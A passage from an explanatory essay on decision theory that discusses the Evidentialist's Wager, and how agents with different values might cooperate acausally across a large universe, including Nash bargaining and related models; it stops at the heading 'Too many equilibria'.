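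If you care about average welfare, you can still accept the wager when you know that the world is large, because dividing by the population shrinks the stakes under both theories by the same factor. The wager is weaker if you aren't sure how large the world is. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that a trillion people will choose as you do, and a 90% chance that you are alone. If you care about the total, about 900 billion lives are at stake under EDT and one under CDT. If you care about the average, the stakes under EDT are only about ten times those under CDT, so you need a credence in EDT of more than about 1/11 to accept the wager.

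### Contrarians and evil twins

Some agents might tend to take two boxes when you take one. If they were as common as agents who tend to choose as you do, the two groups' effects would cancel out. MacAskill and colleagues think this is unlikely unless you have reason to consider yourself unusual, and Oesterheld's limits on negative correlation support their view.

Evil twins pose a different problem because they choose as you do but want the opposite. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be a striking coincidence if agents who share your aims and agents who oppose them balanced exactly. If there are more allies, the stakes under EDT are high and favour taking one box. If there are more opponents, the stakes are still high but favour taking both, so EDT and CDT agree.

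That argument is incomplete because you can be sure that one group is larger without knowing which. Under EDT, you act on the balance you expect. If you think allies and opponents are equally likely to be in the majority, and by the same margin, their expected effect is zero and the wager gives you no reason to favor EDT.

You do have some reason to expect more allies than opponents, though. You know that at least one agent, yourself, combines your way of thinking with your aims. Evolved creatures also probably prefer health to disease much more often than the reverse. Even a slight majority of allies is enough if there are many counterparts. Among a billion perfectly correlated agents, expecting 50.0001% to be allies and the rest opponents gives you the equivalent of 2,000 extra allies. Expecting a majority is harder to justify on issues where evolved creatures have no reason to agree, such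 as whether equality matters more than total welfare.

### Being ruled by tiny credences

If ten billion people are sure to choose as you do, you should take one box as long as you give EDT more than about a one-in-90-billion chance of being right. Many people distrust any argument whose conclusion depends on such a small probability.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that letting a tiny chance of enormous value outweigh a modest certainty is better than the alternatives. If you refuse to do this, you must either rank some gambles inconsistently or let minute differences in probability change your mind, and your choices must sometimes depend on remote events you can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. These are serious problems, but they concern gambles over what will happen. You could accept Wilkinson's argument for those gambles and still doubt that it applies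 to the probability of being wrong about rationality.

A simpler reply is that the wager doesn't need a tiny credence. If your credence in EDT is 1% and the predictor is perfect, twelve people who choose alike are enough for the wager to work. Someone who ignores every probability below one in a million can still accept this version of the wager.

How much credence EDT deserves therefore matters. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that Lewis was right to accuse EDT of recommending an irrational policy of "managing the news". But they argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, because other theories, including functional decision theory (FDT), also recommend taking one box. If they are right, you should lower your credence in EDT, but not necessarily in every theory that takes correlated choices into account. MacAskill and colleagues say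 that the wager works for FDT too. However, *N* may then be much smaller, since only agents who share your decision procedure count.

### A million lives for a stick of gum

The case in which the gum and the medicine swap roles is a bigger problem for the wager than MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. A transparent box contains a million doses. A closed box contains another million and a stick of gum if the predictor expected you to take only the closed box, and is empty otherwise. Under EDT, you expect a million doses whether you take one box or both, and taking only the closed box also gets you the gum. Under CDT, taking only the closed box leaves a million people to die. MacAskill and colleagues use the intuition that you should take both boxes to support hedging.

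But counterparts multiply small gains, such as a stick of gum, as well as lives. Suppose a life is worth a billion sticks of gum and your credence in EDT is 1%. Once about 10^17 people are certain to choose as you do, the wager favours leaving the million visible doses behind. With enough counterparts, then, the argument contradicts one of the intuitions that support it. A defender can reply that the intuition is about a world without counterparts, and that if the predictor is reliable, everyone who leaves the doses finds a million more in the other box. That reply will persuade people who already find EDT plausible, but the wager is meant for people who find it mostly implausible.

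Causal stakes can be very large in ordinary life too. Suppose that helping distant agents would take resources that could otherwise help to prevent human extinction, with 10^16 future lives at stake. Then *c* is enormous, and the wager favours helping only if *G* is more than 1/*p* times *c*. Having many counterparts is not enough to make *G* that large. If they are in the same position, each of them gives up as much as you do by making the same choice, and under EDT an altruist has to subtract all those losses from *G*.

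Another difficulty is that the wager can favour an even more extravagant theory over EDT. An evidential decision theorist who also accepts the self-indication assumption counts her copies twice. Even if that is a mistake, someone who weights theories by their stakes should give the double-counting version *N* times as much weight as ordinary EDT, so a small credence in it could decide what she does. To avoid this, she needs to limit how far high stakes can make up for implausibility, and a sceptic about EDT can ask why that limit shouldn't also apply to the wager.

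### If the universe is infinite

Simple totals can't distinguish the two choices in an infinite universe, so MacAskill and colleagues compare the expected value of each act inside growing spheres. A larger sphere contains more correlated agents, so the stakes grow without limit under EDT but stay at one dose under CDT.

Any credence in EDT above zero is therefore enough to favour taking one box, if the sphere is large enough. You also no longer need to settle the common unit, because this would hold even if a life under CDT counted as much as a trillion lives under EDT. The argument assumes that allies outnumber opponents in every sphere beyond a certain size, and that the causal effects of your choice are finite, or at least that you can't predict the endless ones. If there is some chance that you could predictably cause good effects forever, the stakes under CDT may grow without limit too.

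The spheres conflict with a principle called Pareto, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people at the same levels of welfare. If everyone were moved so that the patients of your contrarian counterparts were all closer to you than the patients of those who choose as you do, the spheres would favour taking both boxes, although nobody's welfare would have changed. But Amanda Askell has shown that if you keep Pareto and some other plausible assumptions, a great many pairs of infinite worlds can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that you will probably accept a ranking that supports the wager if you want to avoid widespread incomparability. If you accept incomparability, EDT may give you no verdict about the universe as a whole, which would leave no evidential stakes to support the wager.

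### Long shots

Wilkinson (2022) explains in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that counterparts can also change how an evidential decision theorist treats risk. Suppose you can either save one person from drowning for certain, or spin a roulette wheel that has a one in 37 chance of saving 38 people and otherwise saves nobody. Spinning saves slightly more people on average, about 1.03, but many people would choose the certain rescue because spinning carries a 97% chance that everyone drowns.

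Suppose a million people each face a choice like this, with their own wheel, and all choose as you do. If you all play safe, you save a million people. Spinning is reckless for one person, but if you all spin, you will probably save about 1,027,000 people, and the chance that you save fewer than a million is below one in 100,000.

You can express a dislike of risk by valuing each outcome at the square root of the number of lives saved. If you choose alone, the safe option is then worth 1 and the wheel about 0.17. If 1,000 people choose alike, the safe option is worth 31.6 and the wheels 31.9, so you should spin. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory instead lets you give unlikely gains less weight than their probability. If you treat a gain with probability *q* as though its probability were *q*², spinning becomes better only when about 17,000 people choose alike.

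Some people will still choose the safer option if they have finitely many counterparts. There may be too few counterparts to overcome their risk aversion, or repetition may not reduce it at all. Wilkinson argues that with infinitely many counterparts, the option with the higher expected value is certain to turn out better when you compare outcomes within growing spheres, so there is no risk left to avoid. Wilkinson lets readers decide whether to give up risk aversion or count this result against EDT.

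This argument depends on the wheels being independent. Imagine instead that you are a doctor choosing between a proven treatment that saves one patient and a new drug that has a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The drug works either for every doctor who uses it or for none. If a million doctors choose it, there is still a 97% chance that they save nobody. Adding more doctors increases the number of patients lost if the drug fails, but doesn't reduce the chance of failure.

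Wilkinson replies that the averaging still works if the dependence between outcomes fades to nothing with distance, which seems plausible for most choices. Dependence plausibly fades for luck and local circumstances. But chemistry is the same throughout our island universe, so the dependence may not fade at all when the outcome turns on whether a drug works, or whether a general strategy for doing good is sound.

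Uncertainty about decision theory is shared in the same way. If CDT is correct, it is presumably correct for all your counterparts, so having more of them doesn't spread the risk of following the wrong theory. Someone who dislikes long shots can therefore spin the wheel along with a million others and still refuse to stake lives on a theory she thinks has a 1 in 9,000 chance of being correct.

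## Why would agents with different values help each other without contact?

The doctors in the Evidentialist's Wager all want to save lives, so each is glad when the others choose well. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), however, you give up something you want so that strangers can have something they want but you don't care about.

In Oesterheld's example, a suffering reducer can either gain 1 unit by her own standards or provide 100 units to distant agents with other values. Suppose a distant art lover can likewise give up 1 unit by her own standards to relieve suffering worth 100 units to the suffering reducer. Neither can contact, reward or punish the other. The 2023 introduction to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes such cases as a collective prisoner's dilemma.

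If the suffering reducer helps, she certainly loses 1 unit, so her choice has to be strong enough evidence of the art lover's. Oesterheld's condition for two agents in this position is

benefit received > cost of helping ÷ [P(C | C) − P(C | D)],

where the bracket is how much your cooperating raises the probability that the other agent cooperates. If the other agent is 80% likely to choose as you do, the difference is 0.6, and you should help when the benefit is more than 5/3 of the cost. With a benefit of 100 and a cost of 1, a difference of just over one percentage point is enough.

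This leaves out everyone who shares your values. If your choice is evidence about theirs, you should expect them to neglect your shared aims too when you help agents with different values. Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil's *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs* includes them in a model with a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or split $3 evenly among all the agents' values. Your choice shifts the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.2 percentage points if it shares your values and by 0.1 points if it doesn't. If you take the dollar, you can expect about 20 more agents with your values to take theirs, so your values gain about $21. If you share, your values gain about $30, nearly all of it from agents with different values.

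Only the ratio of the two percentages matters, because doubling both would roughly double both totals and you would still share. Sharing turns $1 into $3 in this model, so it stops being worthwhile once your choice is about three times as strong a sign of what agents with your values will do as of what the others will do. DiGiovanni suspects that the ratio is large, and if he is right, adding more counterparts won't make sharing worthwhile.

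### Who can take part

Distant agents can't help someone who cares only about her own actions or state of mind. If a woman's only aim is never to lie, nothing that happens in another galaxy makes her more honest. But distant agents can help her if she also wants other people to lie less. Oesterheld thinks most people care about results to some extent, including people who reject consequentialism, the view that only results matter. In a survey of philosophers that he cites, 24% called themselves consequentialists, but 68% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five.

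She must also care about what happens in faraway places. Someone who wants only a comfortable life for herself doesn't meet this condition, because nobody beyond the cosmic horizon can make her more comfortable. Many people may barely meet it. Oesterheld notes that most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give little to charities that save children abroad.

To help a distant agent, others have to be able to work out what it wants. If a species wanted every mountain to bear a forty-digit number that its ancestors picked at random, no outsider could guess the number. Yudkowsky thinks human values are also easy to get badly wrong. An agent that understood all of them except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single wonderful experience, repeated forever. Oesterheld replies that a boring paradise would still be much better than a world full of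 suffering. He adds that an agent doesn't need to help any particular species. Help that gets one species' values slightly wrong will probably suit another species if evolved agents' values lie close together, with few gaps, but it may suit nobody if those values form small, isolated clusters.

Even if you know what someone wants, you may be unable to provide it. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, who are excellent decision theorists but care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies can't exist under our laws of physics, and they don't care about simulated Namuhs, so we can do nothing for them. He also imagines a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who value only new knowledge, so a theorem counts only the first time anyone proves it. We don't know what they have already proved, and they would probably discover on their own anything we could prove.

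Finally, helping has to create more value than it uses up. Suppose one universe has a queen who wants only paperclips, another has a king who wants only staples, and each ruler has 100 tons of steel. Every ton the queen turns into staples is a ton she can't turn into paperclips, and the king can only give her back what she gave up. If they also become more efficient as they make more of one product, they will do worse by splitting their steel between paperclips and staples than by ignoring each other.

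### Helping people who can't help you

Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. Each can keep $2 or give the next person $5. B can never repay A, but A still has a reason to help B, because C faces the same choice and will probably help A if A helps B. If all three reason alike, they get $5 each by giving and $2 each by keeping.

Oesterheld describes a circle like this with six people. If they played repeatedly, they could also keep it going through ordinary reciprocity, each giving only after receiving. But one person who didn't pass the favour on would break the circle, and this becomes more likely as the circle grows. ECL works equally well in a circle of any size, because each person needs to resemble only the one who can help them.

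Now remove the link from C back to A, so that the circle becomes a chain.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Helps B, because C will probably help A | Helps C, because A will probably help B | Helps A, because B will probably help C |
| Chain, everyone knows their place | Keeps the $2, because nobody can help A | Keeps the $2, because A will do so | Has nobody to help |
| Chain, nobody knows their place | Gives | Gives | Gives, but nobody receives it |

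In the last row, each person has a two-thirds chance of having somebody before them. If they all give, each can expect ⅔ × $5 = $3.33, which is still better than $2. If they know their places, A refuses and so does everyone after A, however long the chain is. Oesterheld points out that the 42nd person in a long chain defects only because she has thought through what the previous 41 will do, and might do better not to think about it. Updateless players would give even if they knew their places.

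Agents in a large world may often be in something like a chain, where each can help the next but can't be helped by it in return. Oesterheld's example is Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that no computation could produce it. He thinks there are universes that work like computer programs, whose inhabitants reason much as he does but feel nothing. They may care what happens in Luca's universe, but nothing they do in theirs matters to him. Oesterheld thinks Luca should still help them if he gives up little by doing so, because this makes it more likely that other agents, including some whom Luca can't help, will promote what he values.

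The same reasoning applies to people who cooperate on these grounds with their neighbours but have no idea that other universes exist. They will never help you deliberately, but you may yourself depend on the kindness of agents you don't know about. Someone certain that nobody could ever help her would have no such reason to help them, unless she was updateless, but it is hard to see how anyone could be certain of that about places they can't observe.

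### Whom to leave out, and how hard to try

You can leave out agents who would never cooperate on these grounds. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) says it would be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist, who wouldn't return the favour. Oesterheld needs a different reason, because he doesn't require anyone to return favours. If you exclude these agents, you should expect other superrational cooperators to do the same, which won't hurt you because you are a superrational cooperator yourself. A narrower rule might hurt you, because if you look for excuses to leave out cooperators who are weak or ignorant, you should expect others to look for excuses to leave you out.

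The argument for superrational cooperation is about whom to trade with, not whose welfare matters. Young children, animals and many philosophers don't cooperate superrationally, but Oesterheld still cares about them for their own sake. You may also have an indirect reason to help them, because distant cooperators may care about them too.

In ordinary cooperation, you can sometimes gain by seeming more generous than you are, because people respond to what they see. Distant agents can't see what you do, so all that matters is the evidence your actual policy gives you about theirs. If the suffering reducer makes only a token effort, giving up 0.1 units to provide 10, and the art lover is sure to match her, her net gain falls from 99 units to 9.9. Worrying about how others might cheat also wastes time, and it is evidence that your counterparts are wasting theirs in the same way.

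### Where the gains come from

Promoting strangers' values could be a hundred times as efficient as promoting your own, partly because the best opportunities in a region run out. Suppose a suffering reducer controls one region, an art lover controls another, and each region contains 100 units of suffering. A tenth of a region's resources would remove 90 of those units, but removing the last 10 would take the other nine tenths. Each 1% of a region's resources could instead produce one unit of art.

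| | Suffering removed | Art produced |
|---|---|---|
| Each spends everything on her own aim | 100 | 100 |
| Each spends 10% on suffering and 90% on art | 180 | 180 |

The suffering reducer gains because the easily removed suffering in the other region matters as much to her as the suffering in her own. If each 1% of resources always removed one unit of suffering, the two women would gain nothing by dividing their resources this way. Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern diminishing returns within regions but not across them. They also mention values that are easy to combine. For example, a society of happy people who make art would please both women.

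Stein-Perlman, in *Universes can specialize* (2026), argues that differences between universes matter more. Suppose you want widgets but your universe is much better suited to making diamonds, while people in another universe want diamonds but theirs is better suited to making widgets. You will all get more of what you want if each universe makes what it is relatively good at. The trade doesn't have to be a direct swap, since you could make diamonds for one group while another group makes widgets for you. Stein-Perlman concludes that if people mostly get acausal trade right, they will fill our universe with whatever it is relatively best at producing for cooperators everywhere, even if few people here want it.

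Specialisation still requires the right correlations between agents' decisions. In an example from Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL*, Alice wants paperclips and lives where a paperclip costs $6 and a staple costs $1. Bob wants staples and lives where both cost $6. Alice can therefore make six staples by giving up one paperclip, while Bob gives up one staple for every paperclip he makes. Cooperating raises each one's estimate of the chance that the other cooperates by 10 percentage points. Alice would therefore need more than ten paperclips in return for the one she gives up, and Bob would have to give up more than ten staples to make them. Her six staples are worth only 0.6 of a staple to him in expectation, so they can't make a deal.

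Now suppose there are equally huge numbers of Alices and Bobs, and each one's choice shifts the probability for others of the same kind by 20 points. What any single Alice gives up herself is now negligible compared with what she expects the other Alices to give up. For every six staples each Alice makes, she needs each Bob to make more than two paperclips, and the Bobs gain as long as they make fewer than three. Any number in between benefits everyone, though they still have to settle on one. Finnveden's general condition is

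(c_AB × c_BA) ÷ (c_AA × c_BB) × (g_A × g_B) ÷ (l_A × l_B) > 1.

c_AB is how much an Alice's choice changes her estimate of what a Bob will do, and the other *c* terms work the same way. Each *g* is what one side gains from the other's help, and each *l* is what one side gives up. In this example, the result is (0.01 ÷ 0.04) × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible. A deal could still be possible if one group were larger, because each member of the smaller group would have more agents helping it and could give more while still benefiting.

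The researchers Stein-Perlman consulted didn't all agree about the relative importance of specialisation. Stein-Perlman doubts that aims as rigid as maximising paperclips and maximising staples leave much room for compromise goods, which serve several values at once. Emery Cooper expects such goods to be very important, because many values concern groups of complex minds and are partly compatible. Cooper also finds it plausible that universes with different laws of physics would specialise a lot.

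Oesterheld had already considered one way specialisation might discourage trade. The queen may be better at making paperclips than staples because she has more practice, and she knows better which paperclips she wants than which staples the king wants. He expects such advantages to be small at present, because people with very different aims all start by acquiring money and influence, which they could use for almost anything.

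The biggest gains from specialisation probably require trade between regions with different laws of physics. Regions of a single island universe share the same laws, so they differ only in things like their materials and neighbours. Trading with other island universes requires deciding how much weight to give each one, and the measure problem is most severe in that case.

### Objections to specialised universes

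One commenter on *Universes can specialize* objected that people on Earth benefit from the division of labour only because they can ship goods to each other. Stein-Perlman replied that the argument depends on caring about what exists in other universes, and expected many people to care. Commenters also asked how anyone could know that these universes exist. Stein-Perlman mentioned several well-known researchers who seem to take acausal cooperation seriously, but didn't defend the premise itself. Another commenter complained that citing researchers this way tends to stop people thinking. Stein-Perlman answered that readers could treat the post as conditional on acausal cooperation working.

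Someone else suspected that most minds end up with similar values, which would leave them nothing to trade. Stein-Perlman accepts that trade would then be pointless. Oesterheld thinks agents with almost any aims could share a decision theory. He imagines twenty sadists playing the donation game for hours of torture instead of dollars. If they reason alike, they should cooperate, although everyone else would be better off if they didn't.

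The most technical objection came from a commenter, who argued that other universes' output is fixed from your point of view, so making less of what you want is only a loss. This is the causal decision theorist's argument for defecting against a twin, and Stein-Perlman replied by comparing the situation to Newcomb's problem. The commenter then argued that societies willing to make such sacrifices would be very rare. That derivation assumes that societies are more common when their members' total reward is higher, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. But the worry behind it is reasonable, because a society that devotes many of its resources to distant strangers might lose out to neighbours that put everything into growth. This worry applies less to a society that already controls its region and has no rivals.

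### Guessing what distant agents want

We can study values on only one planet, so Oesterheld suggests starting with human values and asking which of them biological and cultural evolution would also tend to produce elsewhere. Many evolved creatures probably care about satisfying the preferences of others who can return favours, since that helps them survive in groups, but they are much less likely to care about the Bible or the United States.

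To use ECL, you need to know what the other agents want to happen in places far from them. Psychologists have found that people think more abstractly about distant things than about nearby ones, and often judge them differently. Someone might support legalising cannabis but dislike her daughter smoking it. Oesterheld expects many intelligent species to show a similar difference, because any animal has to deal with its immediate surroundings, and building a civilisation also takes abstract planning.

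As an illustration, Oesterheld discusses a 2013 study by the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as legalising marijuana or limiting climate change. People's support for a change depended most consistently on whether they thought it would make future people more caring and moral. Expected effects on crime, poverty or technology mattered less. If distant agents are similar to these participants, they may care more about our descendants' characters than a utilitarian would expect. But the study wasn't about aliens, and its participants may have valued kindness only because kind people make others happier.

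Culture affects which members of a species accept ECL. Oesterheld guesses that they are unusually open-minded and philosophical, and that people with unpopular values are more interested because they have more to gain from cooperation. Surveys provide little evidence about this. Among philosophers, taking one box in Newcomb's problem correlates only weakly with other views, at most about 0.15. On LessWrong, about ten times as many people take one box as take two, and members are overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. But LessWrong members may just be typical of early adopters, who can differ from later ones, as computer users in 1970 did. Most distant cooperators might also not be biological.

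People can also mistake their own values for everyone's. Oesterheld thinks you should usually go by what others would want if they were better informed, as when someone asks for a glass of water without knowing it is poisoned. But he admits he is tempted to think environmentalists would agree with him if they learned more about how wild animals suffer. They might just as easily think he would agree with them if he spent more time enjoying nature. If you revise other people's values until they match yours, you should expect your counterparts to do the same with yours.

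Some critics conclude that, because we don't know what distant agents value, we should ignore their values and pursue our own. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth disagree widely, so any one person has little reason to think their values are the most common elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* similarly holds that a minimal version of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) can rely on the values we observe on Earth.

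These replies support including other people's values, but they don't establish how often your help will succeed. Suppose the art lover and the suffering reducer each provide what the other wants in only one attempt in fifty. The 100 units that each hopes to receive are then worth 2 on average. Helping would be worthwhile only if it raised the other's probability of helping by more than 50 percentage points, instead of one.

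## What terms would the parties settle on?

Even if the suffering reducer and the art lover know what each other wants and have both resolved to help, they still have to decide how much. In the earlier example, spending a tenth of each region's resources on suffering and the rest on art gave each woman 180 units of what she wants, compared with 100 if they ignored each other. But any share for suffering between about 6% and 50% would give both at least 100. At 50%, the suffering reducer gets about 189 units and the art lover gets 100. At 6%, it is the other way round. They can't negotiate, so each has to work out alone where in this range the other will settle.

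### One set of weights for everyone

Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where a utility is a number for how good an outcome is by one party's standards. A theorem going back to the economist John Harsanyi supports this. If a compromise ranks one option at least as high as another whenever everyone involved does, it must rank options by some weighted sum.

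The weights should also be the same everywhere. If the suffering reducer spent 5% of her region's resources on suffering and the art lover spent 15%, they would still produce 180 units of art, but they would remove only about 136 units of suffering instead of 180. The art lover would be working on suffering that is harder to remove, while the suffering reducer left easier cases unaddressed. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein proves this more generally for cases where the contributions from different regions simply add up. If everyone uses the same positive weights, nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. If the parties use different weights and their trade-offs change smoothly, somebody could do better without anybody else doing worse.

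This is also a reason not to favour your own values even slightly. Suppose two parties in matching positions can each either gain 100 units or give the other 101. If each weights its own values 2% more heavily than the other's, both will take the 100 and end up with one unit less than if both had given.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and even allows you to give everyone else a weight of zero. Equal weights are meaningless without a common unit of utility, because multiplying all of someone's utilities by 100 doesn't change her preferences. Range normalisation is one way to choose the unit. It sets each party's worst possible outcome to 0 and its best to 1.

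Oesterheld rejects this because it would make a millionaire lose by compromising with a beggar. As an invented example, suppose the millionaire's region has 100 units of resources and the beggar's has 1. In each region, the value produced for an aim is the square root of what is spent on it. Without a compromise, the millionaire gets 10 and the beggar gets 1. Either would get 11 if both regions spent everything on her aims, so range normalisation treats them identically and each region splits its resources evenly between the two sets of aims. Each person then gets √50 + √0.5, or about 7.8. The beggar gains a lot, but the millionaire loses more than a fifth of what she had, so she has no reason to take part.

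Oesterheld thought it more promising to scale the utilities so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes. This method would also treat the beggar and the millionaire alike. Treutlein shows that it can harm someone too. In his example, two players each have two actions, and both get 0 if each does what is best for themselves. After this scaling, the highest total comes from the first player switching to an action that leaves him with -1 and the second player with 3. The second player has nothing to offer in return, because her other action would hurt them both. No deal could have helped the first player, so the example shows only that the method can require a sacrifice when there is nothing to trade. The millionaire's case is a stronger objection, because a deal there could benefit both parties, but equal weights don't lead to it.

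Oesterheld himself proposes that the compromise should give everyone the same expected gain. This still requires a common unit, but a mistake about the unit does less harm because everyone gains something. He leaves open exactly how to calculate the gains, and suggests that parties who contribute more resources should probably get more.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome directly and let the weights follow from it. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no compromise. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over that point:

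(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × ... × (xₙ − dₙ)

Here x₁ is what the first party gets, d₁ is what it gets without a compromise, and so on. Only outcomes in which nobody loses are allowed. If some outcome lets everyone gain, the chosen outcome will too, because the product is zero whenever somebody gains nothing. The unit used to measure each party's gain doesn't affect which outcome is chosen. Making one party's unit 100 times smaller makes every product 100 times larger, so the same outcome still has the largest product.

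For the suffering reducer and the art lover, the solution is to spend exactly 10% on suffering, which gives a product of 80 × 80 = 6,400. Spending 20% would give about 82 × 60, or 4,900. For the millionaire and the beggar, the solution is for both to spend about 7.5% of their resources on the beggar's aims. The millionaire then gets about 10.6 instead of 10, and the beggar gets about 3 instead of 1.

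Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be a focal point, which agents who have never met choose because they expect others to choose it. It is the only rule that satisfies a few simple conditions: no other option would make one party better off without making another worse off, the parties' names and the units of their utilities don't affect the result, and removing options that weren't selected doesn't change it. In a standard model of haggling, two people take turns making offers, with a small risk in each round that the talks collapse. As that risk shrinks towards zero, their agreement approaches the Nash solution. If you look for a simple, principled rule and find this one, that is some evidence that agents who think like you will find it too.

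The best-known rival to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Treutlein objects to how it treats parties who share an aim. Suppose three parties are dividing one unit of surplus, and two of them want the same thing. If *x* goes to the shared aim, those two each gain *x* and the third gains 1 − *x*. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the shared aim a half, as if only one party wanted it. The Nash solution maximises the product of the three gains, *x* · *x* · (1 − *x*), so it gives the shared aim two thirds.

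Treutlein also reports that Google Scholar searches return more than ten times as many papers about Nash's solution, though he admits that Nash's fame and head start may explain this. The count reflects what economists on one planet like to study, so I would put little weight on it as evidence about other planets.

 

Even if distant agents agree on Nash's rule, they can disagree about its inputs, including their beliefs about each other and what would happen without a deal.

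### How doubt shrinks the gains

Treutlein models *n* agents in separate regions, each belonging to a type, which is a class of agents with the same values and circumstances. An agent of type *t* can't see the others' types, so it assigns a probability p(s | t) to any other agent being of type *s*. If everyone follows a plan α, its expected utility is

U_t(α) = u_tt(α) + (n − 1) · Σ p(s | t) · u_st(α),

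where the sum runs over all types *s*, and u_st(α) is what an agent of type *s* contributes to type *t*'s values by doing its part. The first term is what the agent does for itself, and the second is what it expects from everyone else.

Now let α be the plan on which everyone pursues their own aims, and β a compromise. If *n* is large, the first term hardly matters. Subtracting U_t(α) from U_t(β) then shows that type *t* gains from the compromise if

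Σ p(s | t) · [u_st(β) − u_st(α)] > p(t | t) · [u_tt(α) − u_tt(β)],

where the sum now leaves out type *t* itself. The left side is what the other types' cooperation adds, weighted by how likely *t* thinks those types are. The right side is what *t*'s own type gives up, weighted in the same way. Your personal sacrifice has dropped out.

Whether a deal is possible can depend on the number of agents. Suppose there are two equally likely types, and each agent can contribute either 2 units to each type's values or 3 units to its own type's values alone. With two agents, each expects 4 units if both share and 4.5 if neither does, so they don't benefit from sharing. With ten agents, each expects 20 units if everyone shares and 16.5 if nobody does.

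You may also doubt that agents of the other type reason as you do. Treutlein shows that, with many agents, such doubts have the same effect as believing that type is rarer. So let *q* be the weight you give the other type after allowing for these doubts, and 1 − *q* the weight you give your own.

Suppose the two types are in mirror-image positions, every agent has one unit of resources, and value is again the square root of spending. If every agent gives a share *s* to the other type's aims, the expected value per agent is

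(1 − q) · √(1 − s) + q · √s,

compared with 1 − *q* if nobody gives anything. This is highest when √s ÷ √(1 − s) = q ÷ (1 − q), which means that

s = q² ÷ [(1 − q)² + q²] and the proportional gain is √(1 + (q ÷ (1 − q))²) − 1.

Treutlein compares this with a case in which value is the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. The best share to give is then *q*, and the gain depends on how many units of resources each agent has.

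| Weight on the other type | Share given (square root) | Gain (square root) | Share given (logarithm) | Gain (logarithm, 100 units) | Gain (logarithm, a billion units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3% | 9% |

With square roots, the gain shrinks roughly with the square of *q* as *q* shrinks. Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease", because each agent of the other type gives you less and you also expect fewer of them. Agents can also easily be too generous. If *q* is a quarter and everyone gives more than 36% instead of the ideal 10%, both types do worse than they would without cooperating.

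Gains shrink less with logarithms because a small gift adds so much value. If you have a billion units, the first 1% produces 78% of the value of the whole billion with logarithms, but only 10% with square roots. The percentages in the logarithmic columns depend partly on the arbitrary choice to count one unit of spending as worth zero, so a fairer comparison is how many more resources you would need to do equally well without a deal. When *q* is a tenth, you would need 1.2% more with square roots, 16% more with logarithms and 100 units, and seven times as many with logarithms and a billion units.

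If value rises in proportion to spending, the parties in this example gain nothing unless *q* is more than a half. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may be close to the proportional case, whereas someone who wants at least a few of every kind of beautiful thing may be closer to the logarithmic one.

One type can also be more common than the other. Suppose everyone agrees that three quarters of agents belong to the first type, and value is the square root of spending. Treutlein follows Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in raising each type's gain to the power of its probability before multiplying, so that counting one type as two doesn't change the answer. The majority then gets about 0.92 instead of 0.75, and the minority 0.39 instead of 0.25. Everyone spends about 15% of their resources on the minority's aims, less than its 25% share of the population.

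### Groups of different sizes

When value is proportional to spending, a deal requires the parties to be good at different things. Finnveden's condition for a deal between the paperclip-loving Alices and the staple-loving Bobs covers this case, and you can derive it from what each group needs. Suppose there are n_A Alices and n_B Bobs. Each Alice gives up l_A to provide g_B to the Bobs' values. Each Bob gives up k · l_B to provide k · g_A, where *k* is how much help he chooses to give. The *c* terms are the correlations, as before. The Alices gain if

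n_B · c_AB · k · g_A > n_A · c_AA · l_A,

and the Bobs gain if

n_A · c_BA · g_B > n_B · c_BB · k · l_B.

Some value of *k* satisfies both conditions exactly when the product of their left sides is greater than the product of their right sides. The group sizes and *k* cancel in these products, leaving the condition given earlier, where the value in the example was 1.5. Doubling one group's resources also makes no difference, because it doubles both what the group gives up and what it provides.

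The relative sizes of the two groups affect the terms. If there are equal numbers of Alices and Bobs, each Bob has to make between two and three paperclips for every six staples each Alice makes. If there are twice as many Alices as Bobs, each Bob has to make between four and six.

The group sizes cancel only if the two groups agree on them. If each group thinks its own kind is twice as common as the other, the 1.5 becomes 0.375 and no deal is possible. Finnveden points out that the groups could disagree in this way if both take their own existence as evidence that agents like them are common.

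Finnveden treats making staples and making paperclips as the same choice by describing it more abstractly. Each party looks for a joint plan that everyone would expect to gain from and that is easy to settle on independently, and then does its part. The Alices and Bobs do different things, but they follow the same procedure, so one party's decision to follow it can be good evidence that the others will too. Finnveden admits that this may fail if everyone is guessing wildly about what the others believe, or if more sophisticated agents would use a very different procedure.

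### Too many equilibria

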